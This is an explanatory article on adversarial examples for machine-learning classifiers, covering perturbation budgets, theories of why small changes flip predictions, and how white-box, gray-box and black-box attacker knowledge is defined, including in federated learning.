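# Adversarial examples: how small perturbations cause misclassification, and what white-box, gray-box and black-box attackers can do in centralized and federated learning

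## Adversarial examples and federated learning: the basic ideas

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. For example, an attacker might change the pixel values of a correctly labeled photograph by amounts a person would hardly see, causing the classifier to label it as something else. How easily an attacker can do this depends on what they know about the model. Federated learning, in which many participants train a model together without pooling their data, changes who has that knowledge.

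### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. For a grayscale image, $x$ is a list of brightness values, one per pixel; a color image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The output also depends on the classifier's weights $w$, which are numbers that training adjusts.

Training needs examples whose correct labels are known. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, starts a supervised learning problem from a distribution over pairs $(x, y)$ of inputs and labels, a loss function, and a class of functions to choose from. The loss $\ell(x, y; w)$ measures how badly the classifier does on input $x$ when the right label is $y$. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a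 probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30. Training lowers the average loss in small steps,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w \ell(x, y; w),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla_w \ell$, the gradient with respect to the weights, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises.

The loss also depends on the input, so one can hold the weights fixed and change the image instead. The gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \ell$, is computed with the same calculus as in training. It has one entry per pixel, which shows whether to brighten or darken that pixel to increase the loss.

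A linear classifier with two input values illustrates both gradients. Its score is $g(x) = w \cdot x$, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". Let $w = (2, -1)$ and $x = (0.5, 0.8)$. The score is $1.0 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so the classifier outputs "cat". The gradient of the score is $x$ with respect to the weights and $w$ with respect to the input. An attacker can therefore lower the score by reducing the first input value and raising the second. Changing each by 0.1 gives $(0.4, 0.9)$ and a score of $-0.1$, so the classifier outputs "dog".

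### The perturbation and its budget

Suppose the classifier gets $x$ right, so that $f(x) = y$. An adversarial example for $x$ is an input

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne y.$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, every pixel value in $x'$ must also stay within the permitted range. The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of a list of numbers, and the choice of norm affects which perturbations fit within the budget.

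The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. Image files commonly store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. An $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$ therefore lets each channel of each pixel change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image can change by as much at the same time.

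The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Limiting it caps the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute that change across the image. In a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, changing all 784 pixels by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ norm of $28 \times 8/255$, about 0.88, while turning one pixel from black to white gives an $L_2$ norm of 1. These changes are similar in size under $L_2$, but under $L_\infty$ the second is about 32 times as large as the first. A claim about robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, therefore means little without the norm, the budget and the attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) covers attacks for these two norms and for a third measure, $L_0$, which counts how many values changed.

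### Which error, and at what stage

An untargeted attack only has to cause a wrong label, which is all the definition above requires. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as making the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. This is harder whenever there are more than two classes. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, calls these attacks "error-generic" and "error-specific", respectively.

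Adversarial examples are used in evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input at prediction time without changing the model. In data poisoning, the attacker instead inserts or modifies training samples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also lists model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. In federated learning, a participant can do this by sending a malicious update. Some attacks require access to both the training data and the inputs at prediction time. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to inputs that they want the model to misclassify.

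Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its architecture and weights, a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and read its outputs, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between.

### The two papers of 2013

Researchers studied how to evade classifiers well before the term "adversarial example" existed. Vassilev and colleagues cite two papers on linear spam filters, by Dalvi and colleagues (2004) and by Lowd and Meek (2005). *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) gave a method for attacking any classifier with a differentiable score. The attacker follows the gradient with respect to the input towards the "legitimate" side, staying within a maximum distance of the original. The main test was on a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords. Removing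 content from a PDF tends to break it, but adding content is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts, and distance was measured by the number of keywords added. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The plain attack worked much less well on neural networks, because their score was nearly flat around most malicious files and the gradient gave little direction. Adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones largely solved this problem.

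The other paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), studied deep networks for images and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that gives an image $x$ a chosen label $l$, which means minimizing $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x + r) = l$, with all pixels kept between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for label $l$, and searched for a weighting that gave a small perturbation that still produced the label. They succeeded on every sample they tried, in all the networks they studied. One of these, AlexNet, which recognizes objects in photographs, labeled all the altered photographs in their illustration "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps.

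Experiments on handwritten digits by Szegedy and colleagues suggest that such networks err because of the direction of a perturbation, not because they are sensitive to noise in general. The researchers measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. A small network with two hidden layers misclassified every training digit at an average distortion of 0.058, yet random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Some perturbations made for one network also fooled another. When the researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data, test images perturbed against the first raised the second's error from 2.1% to only 5.9%. When they increased the distortion to 0.1, the second network's error reached 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

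Depth is not the cause either. In the same experiments, the least regularized linear classifier failed at an average distortion of 0.062, close to the figure for the network with hidden layers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that people often took the results for a flaw specific to deep networks, although linear models have the same problem.

### Why a norm is only a stand-in

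The budget is meant to ensure that a person would not notice the change and that the original label is still correct, but a limit on a norm guarantees neither. The norm ignores what is in the picture, so a change of 8 brightness steps that is invisible in gravel may show as speckle in a clear sky. With a large enough budget, the image can also turn into something else. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues let the attack change the gray levels of a "3" by up to 5,000 in total, which is 2.5% of the greatest possible change for an image of that size. One version of the attack produced an image that still looked little like the "7" the classifier took it for. Another version, under the same limit, produced a blend of a 3 and a 7, for which "7" is no longer clearly a wrong answer.

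Norms also leave out many changes that work for an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier. Anyone can see the frames and stickers, but they don't look like an attack. Such changes also appear in real use. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without optimization. Text raises a different difficulty, since swapping a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. For PDF malware, how a change looks to a person hardly matters, which is why Biggio and colleagues hold that the right distance depends on the application and should reflect the effort the manipulation requires from the attacker.

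Norm budgets remain the standard in research because a computer can check them instantly, an optimizer can stay within them, and laboratories can compare results under the same budget. But showing that a model resists every change within 8/255 in $L_\infty$ does not show that it resists changes outside that budget.

### Federated learning and the FedAvg round

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term federated learning for training models on private data held on phones and tablets. The devices, or clients, keep their data and send only model updates to a server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this cross-device setting, which may involve billions of devices, from a cross-silo setting with perhaps 2 to 100 organizations, such as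 hospitals or banks.

The basic algorithm is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. One round runs as follows:

1. **Broadcast.** The server picks a set of clients and sends each of them the current global weights $w_t$.
2. **Local training.** Each client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and takes a number of gradient steps on its own data, which gives it local weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. **Upload.** Each client sends its result to the server. The data stay where they are.
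4. **Weighted average.** The server combines the results into new global weights.

If client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples, and the clients in the round have $n$ between them, the average is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k.$$

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 1.0, and two clients each take one gradient step of size 0.1. Client A has 300 examples and a local gradient of 2, so it returns $1.0 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$. Client B has 100 examples and a gradient of $-4$, so it returns 1.4. The server weights each result by the client's share of the examples and gets $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 1.4 = 0.95$. An unweighted average would have given 1.1, moving the weight in the opposite direction. When each client takes one step using all its data, the result matches one step of gradient descent on the pooled data. FedAvg normally lets clients take many steps before they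 report, which reduces communication but breaks this equivalence.

Averaging can fail when models start from different weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 examples and averaged their weights. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but it did better on the full training set than either classifier when they had started from the same weights.

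The first step matters most to an attacker. Federated learning keeps the data away from the server, but it gives the model to the clients. Unless the operator takes extra measures to conceal the weights, every client in a FedAvg round can read all of them, which is far more access than outside users of a finished product usually have. However, Avent and colleagues explain that the weights clients receive during training are temporary versions, and that a model reaches users only after a separate evaluation and launch. A client's copy may therefore differ somewhat from the model that is eventually released.

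Clients' data also differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's examples are in effect a random draw from one common pool, which is rare in federated learning. Avent and colleagues classify non-IID data by what varies between clients. The mix of labels may differ, as with kangaroos, which appear in photographs from Australia and from zoos. The inputs may differ while the rule for labeling them stays the same, as when people write the same word with a different slant. One label can cover inputs that look different, such as parked cars with and without snow on them. Clients may also give the same input different labels, since people disagree about the sentiment of a phrase. Some clients have far more data than others. Most experiments imitate only differences in the mix of labels, by dividing an existing dataset among simulated clients according to label,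 so their results may not carry over to real clients, whose data can differ in several of these ways at once.

When the same input should get different labels on different clients, no single global model can suit them all. Personalized federated learning therefore gives each client its own model, related to the others but with different weights. A participant who wants to attack another client no longer has that client's exact model and has to work from a related one.

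## Why a small change can alter a prediction

### Many small changes that add up

A perturbation $\delta$ changes a linear classifier's score $w \cdot x$ by $w \cdot \delta$. To raise the score as far as an $L_\infty$ budget allows, the attacker changes each value by the full $\epsilon$, in the direction of the sign of its weight:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1.$$

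The sum of the absolute weights is called the $L_1$ norm. Reversing every sign in the perturbation lowers the score by the same amount. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* writes the change in score as $\epsilon m n$, for $n$ input values with an average weight size of $m$. Adding more pixels increases this change, while the $L_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$.

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the worst-case perturbation changes each value by 8 brightness steps and moves the score by $3072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255$, or about 0.96. If the attacker changes each value by the same amount but picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the change in score has a standard deviation of $\epsilon \|w\|_2 = 8/255 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.017. If the image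 is on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of 0.5, the worst-case perturbation flips the label, but a random one would have to move the score by almost 29 standard deviations to do so.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. A common unit, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay active, a network of ReLUs is exactly linear in its input. If this near-linearity makes networks vulnerable, an attack designed for a linear model should also work on a deep one. The 2014 paper tested this on handwritten digits with a single step along the sign of the gradient, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable. The error rate reached 99.9% for a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network, whose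 average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points, misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% in those wrong answers.

The strict version of the linear account requires an image and its adversarial counterpart to lie in the same linear region of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, which rules out the strict version. It also found that the network's slope changes more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. A looser version could still hold, because the path between the two images can cross many regions with similar slopes, and the network's score then changes roughly linearly.

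The linear argument also takes the weights as given. The attack in the example succeeds because $\epsilon \|w\|_1$ is larger than the margin, but the argument does not explain why training would produce weights that satisfy this condition.

### Features that predict the label but are easy to flip

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that training produces them because they are accurate. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labeled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

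$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. For example, each of the 3,072 values might be on average 0.01 above the overall mean in pictures of cats and 0.01 below it in pictures of dogs, with independent random variation of 0.2. A single value is almost useless for telling them apart, but the average of all the values varies by only $0.2/\sqrt{3072}$, about 0.0036, so its sign gives the right label about 99.7% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move that average from 0.010 to $-0.021$ in a typical cat picture. After scaling, the feature's correlation with the label is 0.94 on clean pictures, and the worst-case expression is $-2.0$. Real pixel values are not independent, but the example shows how a feature can predict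 labels accurately on clean pictures and still fail under a small change.

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the use of such features. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The most accurate classifier in this case weighs each direction by how far apart the classes are relative to their spread. A gap of 0.1 with a spread of 0.1 is as informative as a gap of 1 with a spread of 1, but an attacker can cross the smaller gap with a tenth of the change.

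Their main experiment tested whether real networks can learn from such features alone:

1. Take a training image and choose a target class $t$, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true class.
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary trained network classify the image as $t$.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label $t$. To a person it still looks like the original class, so the label seems wrong.
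4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unmodified images with their true labels.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The new networks reached these accuracies on the ordinary test images:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
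| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give about 10% accuracy. The bottom row, where the labels follow a fixed rule, has the lowest numbers but is the cleaner evidence. With random targets, the perturbation may also slightly shift the robust features towards the new label, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh that found a small amount of accuracy could come from this. Under a fixed rule, every dog might be labelled "cat" in training, so a network that relied on what a person sees would call the test dogs cats. Relying on visible content would therefore lower accuracy, but the network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

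In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They started with a network that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the network's last internal layer responded to both images in the same way. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary network to create the images instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

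If this account is correct, any method that pushes a network towards non-robust features should preserve accuracy and increase vulnerability. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found this pattern in face recognition while studying attacks that reconstruct the faces a model was trained on. They reversed adversarial training so that the model relied less on robust features. Successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%, and the models were more accurate than those with competing defenses but more vulnerable to adversarial examples. This evidence supports the account less directly than the relabeling experiment does, because the researchers inferred which features the models used from the models' behavior.

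The main evidence that non-robust features don't fully explain adversarial examples is that some adversarial examples don't use them. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations from which a new network could not learn a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Non-robust features are enough to make a classifier vulnerable, but removing them might not remove every adversarial example.

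### High-dimensional geometry

Some theories explain vulnerability without referring to features. On a sphere with many dimensions, almost every point is close to any region that isn't tiny. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of it. The isoperimetric inequality, which limits how isolated a region of a given size can be, then implies that about 99% of all points lie within roughly 0.084 of an error, whatever the shape of that 1%. On a sphere in three dimensions, a point's nearest error could be almost on the opposite side.

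The isoperimetric argument is only part of the explanation. It implies that any classifier with a nonzero error rate is vulnerable and that training can do little to change this, but it applies to data spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs are not. The number of dimensions also cannot be the only cause, because the altered images of Ilyas and colleagues had as many pixels as the originals, yet ordinary training on them gave a more robust classifier. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that the isoperimetric argument explains why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why one step along the gradient is enough to find them. The paper proves that such a step succeeds for fully connected networks with random weights.

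### A theorem for random convolutional networks

Most image classifiers of the past decade have been convolutional, with each layer applying the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely and Mehalel (February 2026) extended the result to these networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. The networks they consider sort inputs into two classes by the sign of the output. For a fixed input whose values all lie between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of constant $L_2$ length reverses that sign with probability at least 0.95 over the choice of random weights.

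If most of the $d$ input values are not close to zero, the input itself has a length of around $\sqrt{d}$. A step of constant length is then a perturbation of order

$$\|\delta\|_2 \approx \frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For 3,072 values, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 1.8%. The theorem multiplies this figure by an unspecified constant that depends on the network's depth and activation function (the nonlinear function applied after each layer). Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ norm of about 1.7, which is also a constant-sized step. In general, the guarantee cannot be much smaller, because a random linear score typically places $x$ about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$ from its boundary, and any perturbation that flips the label has to cover that distance.

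The proof is close in spirit to the linear argument. Daniely and Mehalel show that, with high probability, the output is at most some constant $a$ in size and its gradient has a length of at least $C$. They also show that the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$ of the input. It therefore keeps a length of at least $2C/3$ throughout that ball. Following it for a distance of $2a/C$ changes the output by at least

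$$\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a,$$

which is enough to reverse the sign. This sketch follows the gradient continuously, and the full proof obtains the same result with a single step.

The proof requires that the network's depth be constant, that the input have enough positions, and that the number of channels (the values stored at each position) not grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation must also have a continuous second derivative, which excludes the ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for ReLUs.

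The most important restriction is that the theorem assumes the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, as they typically are before training. It doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights depend on the data and on each other. It does show that a network can be highly sensitive without having learned any features, robust or otherwise. But a random network hasn't learned to classify correctly in the first place, and the theorem doesn't establish whether training reduces this sensitivity, preserves it or replaces it with another kind.

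### Interference between features in superposition

The remaining account concerns how a trained network stores what it has learned. In interpretability research, a feature is usually a direction in the space of a layer's activations, so the word here refers to something inside the network and not to a function of the input. A layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$, of length 1, and strength $a_i$, then reading off feature $j$ gives

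$$v_j \cdot \sum_i a_i v_i = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The last sum is interference. It usually stays small because an ordinary input activates only a few features. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others. An input that fully activates three of those others adds 0.15 to the feature's reading, while an attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of only 0.1 adds 0.5. Small contributions add up as they do across pixels in the linear argument, but here the overlaps inside the network determine which changes to the input matter.

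Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making each feature active less often leads the network to store more of them. Vulnerability rose with the amount of superposition, except for a dip where features shared a dimension in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. The researchers could not vary superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image network, so they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity down into features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained models more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Strong adversarial examples also activated about 2.8 times as many features as clean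 images in the last layer they examined, which fits the account but does not show that interference caused the errors.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best perturbation from the overlaps and compared it with those found by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps within the budget. Their synthetic task has a formula for the true label, so they could check that a perturbation had fooled the network without changing the correct answer. When they forced the network to represent its classes in a third as many dimensions, the PGD perturbations closely matched the predicted direction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. When the network had one dimension per class, it learned directions at right angles, and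 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The match is weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and narrowed the layer before the output. They then compared how successful attacks changed the scores of uninvolved classes with the changes expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional model classified just 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the account fits the less accurate model better. Attacks still succeeded against the ten-dimensional model, so overlap between the output classes cannot be the main cause there. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability and leave open how much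 overlaps in earlier layers contribute.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, although it should if superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples. The paper estimated the number of features in several kinds of image networks. On simple tasks with ample capacity, adversarial training could increase the number of features while making the network more robust. The number fell when the task was hard or the network small. These estimates, like the ResNet18 results, depend on sparse autoencoders, but the finding is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that fewer features mean more robustness.

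In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. He built toy data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which he treated as non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at every setting he tested, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100. The design partly guarantees this result. The strong features had 30 times the amplitude of the weak ones, and the attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, which the strong features dominate, so the attack could easily overwhelm the weak features. The model also reconstructed its input instead of predicting labels, so the experiment doesn't show that classifiers drop the features that Ilyas and colleagues identified.

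The two accounts also disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues say it depends on the data and on the changes the attacker is allowed to make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in a network that doesn't.

### What the accounts imply for transfer

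An adversarial example transfers if a model other than the one the attacker computed it for also misclassifies it. Geometry alone gives little reason to expect transfer. The isoperimetric argument places an error near almost every input, but two models' errors could lie in different directions. The theorem on random networks doesn't predict transfer either. For example, two independently drawn linear scores have nearly perpendicular weight vectors in high dimensions, so a small step that lowers one score hardly changes the other.

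In the linear account, adversarial examples transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, and a perturbation only has to point roughly along the gradient to work. The 2014 paper compared the errors of different models on adversarial examples made for a deep network. When a shallow linear classifier was also wrong, it assigned the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. Shared linear behavior explains much of that agreement but, as the paper acknowledges, not all of it.

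Ilyas and colleagues expect adversarial examples to transfer between models because models trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features. They trained five network designs on relabeled images made with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this pattern, since they neither transferred nor taught a new network anything useful. If this explanation is right, an attacker with data similar to a model's training data could build an effective stand-in for the model without knowing its architecture.

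Under the superposition account, similar training data may not be enough for attacks to transfer between networks if the data allow each network to organize its features differently. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks on the same kind of data from different random starting weights, and varied how strongly the input features occurred together. With independent features, each network arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 33% when features occurred in pairs, and to 98% when a pattern across all the classes constrained the networks to nearly the same arrangement.

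## What white-box, gray-box and black-box mean

Researchers usually sort attackers by knowledge into white-box, gray-box and black-box, but they disagree about the boundaries. An attacker who has only similar data may have to craft adversarial examples on another model and rely on them transferring to the target, which an attacker who can read the target's weights doesn't need to do.

### NIST's definitions

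Vassilev and colleagues wrote their 2025 taxonomy partly to standardize such terms. Its section on attacker knowledge defines the levels as follows:

- **White-box:** the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings that the developers choose before training, such as the step size).
- **Black-box:** the attacker has minimal knowledge or none. They may be able to query the model, but they know nothing else about how the developers trained it.
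- **Gray-box:** the attacker's knowledge falls anywhere in between. They might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data. They might also have data from the same distribution as the training data and know the feature representation, meaning the numbers that a system extracts from a raw file before the model sees it.

The white-box level also covers adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defense.

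Many researchers would use the term white-box for one of the gray-box examples, the attacker who has the weights but not the training data. This attacker can still compute the gradient $\nabla_x \ell(x, y; w)$ exactly, because the formula contains only the input, the label and the weights. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, define white-box attacks as those that use the model's parameters. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, requires a white-box attacker to know the architecture, the parameters and the distribution of the training data, but not the data themselves.

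The narrower definition is more useful for evasion attacks, because access to the architecture and weights determines whether the attacker can compute exact gradients. Under NIST's wording, a federated client who has the global weights but not the other clients' data would be a gray-box attacker, even though it can attack the model as effectively as someone who also has the data.

### What there is to know

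*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, uses four categories of information (the model, the data, the training process and the defense) instead of three levels.

Information about the model includes its architecture, parameters and outputs. An attacker may know the exact architecture or only a list of candidates, and may see full scores or only a label. Suppose a change to an image lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.90 to 0.70. An attacker who sees full scores can tell that the change helped, but one who sees only the label gets "cat" both times.

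Fenaux and Kerschbaum divide data into the actual training examples, other examples from the same distribution, and data from elsewhere. For a hospital's scan classifier, these might be the scans used in training, later scans from the same machines, and public scans from another country. Someone who has only the later scans knows the data distribution fairly well without having seen any training examples.

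Information about training covers the algorithm and its hyperparameters. An attacker may also know that a defense exists, what kind it is, or exactly how it works. In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) assume that a black-box attacker doesn't know whether there is a defense.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank two pieces of information by whether an attacker could efficiently compute one from the other. Someone with the architecture and weights can compute the scores for any input, and the highest score gives the label. The reverse doesn't work, so the architecture and weights together rank above scores, and scores rank above labels. Neither the architecture alone nor labels rank above the other, because an attacker who knows only the architecture can't work out the labels, and one who sees only labels can't directly determine the architecture.

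This is why a single scale from black-box to white-box can't describe every attacker. An attacker may or may not know each of five things (the architecture, parameters, training data, data distribution and defense) and may see no outputs, only labels, or full scores, which gives $2^5 \times 3 = 96$ combinations. Some are redundant, since an attacker who knows the architecture and parameters can compute the scores, but three names can't distinguish the rest.

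The survey also compared published results of attacks that assume different knowledge. Information about the model had the largest effect on success, but attackers who lacked it could do almost as well in transfer attacks if they knew enough about the training data or training process.

### Knowledge is not capability

An attacker's knowledge is distinct from their capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues list the capabilities separately: control over the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at prediction time, plus the ability to send queries. Query access counts as a capability here, although the answers give the attacker knowledge. An attacker who sees only labels can do much more with a hundred thousand queries than with ten.

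Computing power is another capability. In *SoK*, a separate survey of black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluations should account for how long an attack runs on the attacker's own machine, since some attacks succeed notably more often when researchers account for this time.

An attacker can know a lot but have little control. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiments, even an attacker who knew the detector completely could only add keywords.

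An attacker described as "black-box" can also have an unusually strong capability, because the term describes only what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on systems that recognize wireless devices by small distortions that their hardware leaves in the signal. A black-box attacker with almost no prior knowledge of the system had a success rate of 81.7%. But the researchers added the perturbation directly to the processed signal that enters the classifier, which they describe as a worst case. A real attacker would normally have to transmit a radio signal, and the perturbation would have to survive both transmission and the receiver's processing.

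### Conflicting uses of "gray-box"

"Gray-box" is the vaguest of the three terms, and papers use it for very different attackers. Ma and colleagues divide it into two settings, GB1 and GB2. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, uses it for attackers who have either partial knowledge of the model or similar data. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) also includes anyone who can query the model. In work on federated learning, Shirvani, Ghasemshirazi and Beigzadeh (2024), in *Federated Learning*, describe a black-box attacker with a little inside information. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies a client who uses their own local model to attack another client's.

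| Source | What the "gray-box" attacker has | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, one example | Model and parameters | Training data |
| Vassilev and colleagues, another example | Architecture | Parameters |
| *Beyond Vulnerabilities* | Architecture, or similar training data | Exact weights |
| One review article | Training data | Architecture and parameters |
| Ma and colleagues, GB1 | Information about the model | Training data |
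| Ma and colleagues, GB2 | Training data | Architecture |
| *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* | Part of the white-box knowledge, or query access | The rest |
| Shirvani and colleagues | Some non-public statistics about the target | Almost everything else |
| Xiong and colleagues, in their experiments | Own local model and data | The victim's weights and data |

The term "gray-box" covers both GB1 and GB2, which are opposites. Even this split is ambiguous, because "information about the model" could mean the weights or only the architecture. If it includes the weights, the GB1 attacker can compute exact gradients and is white-box in the narrower sense.

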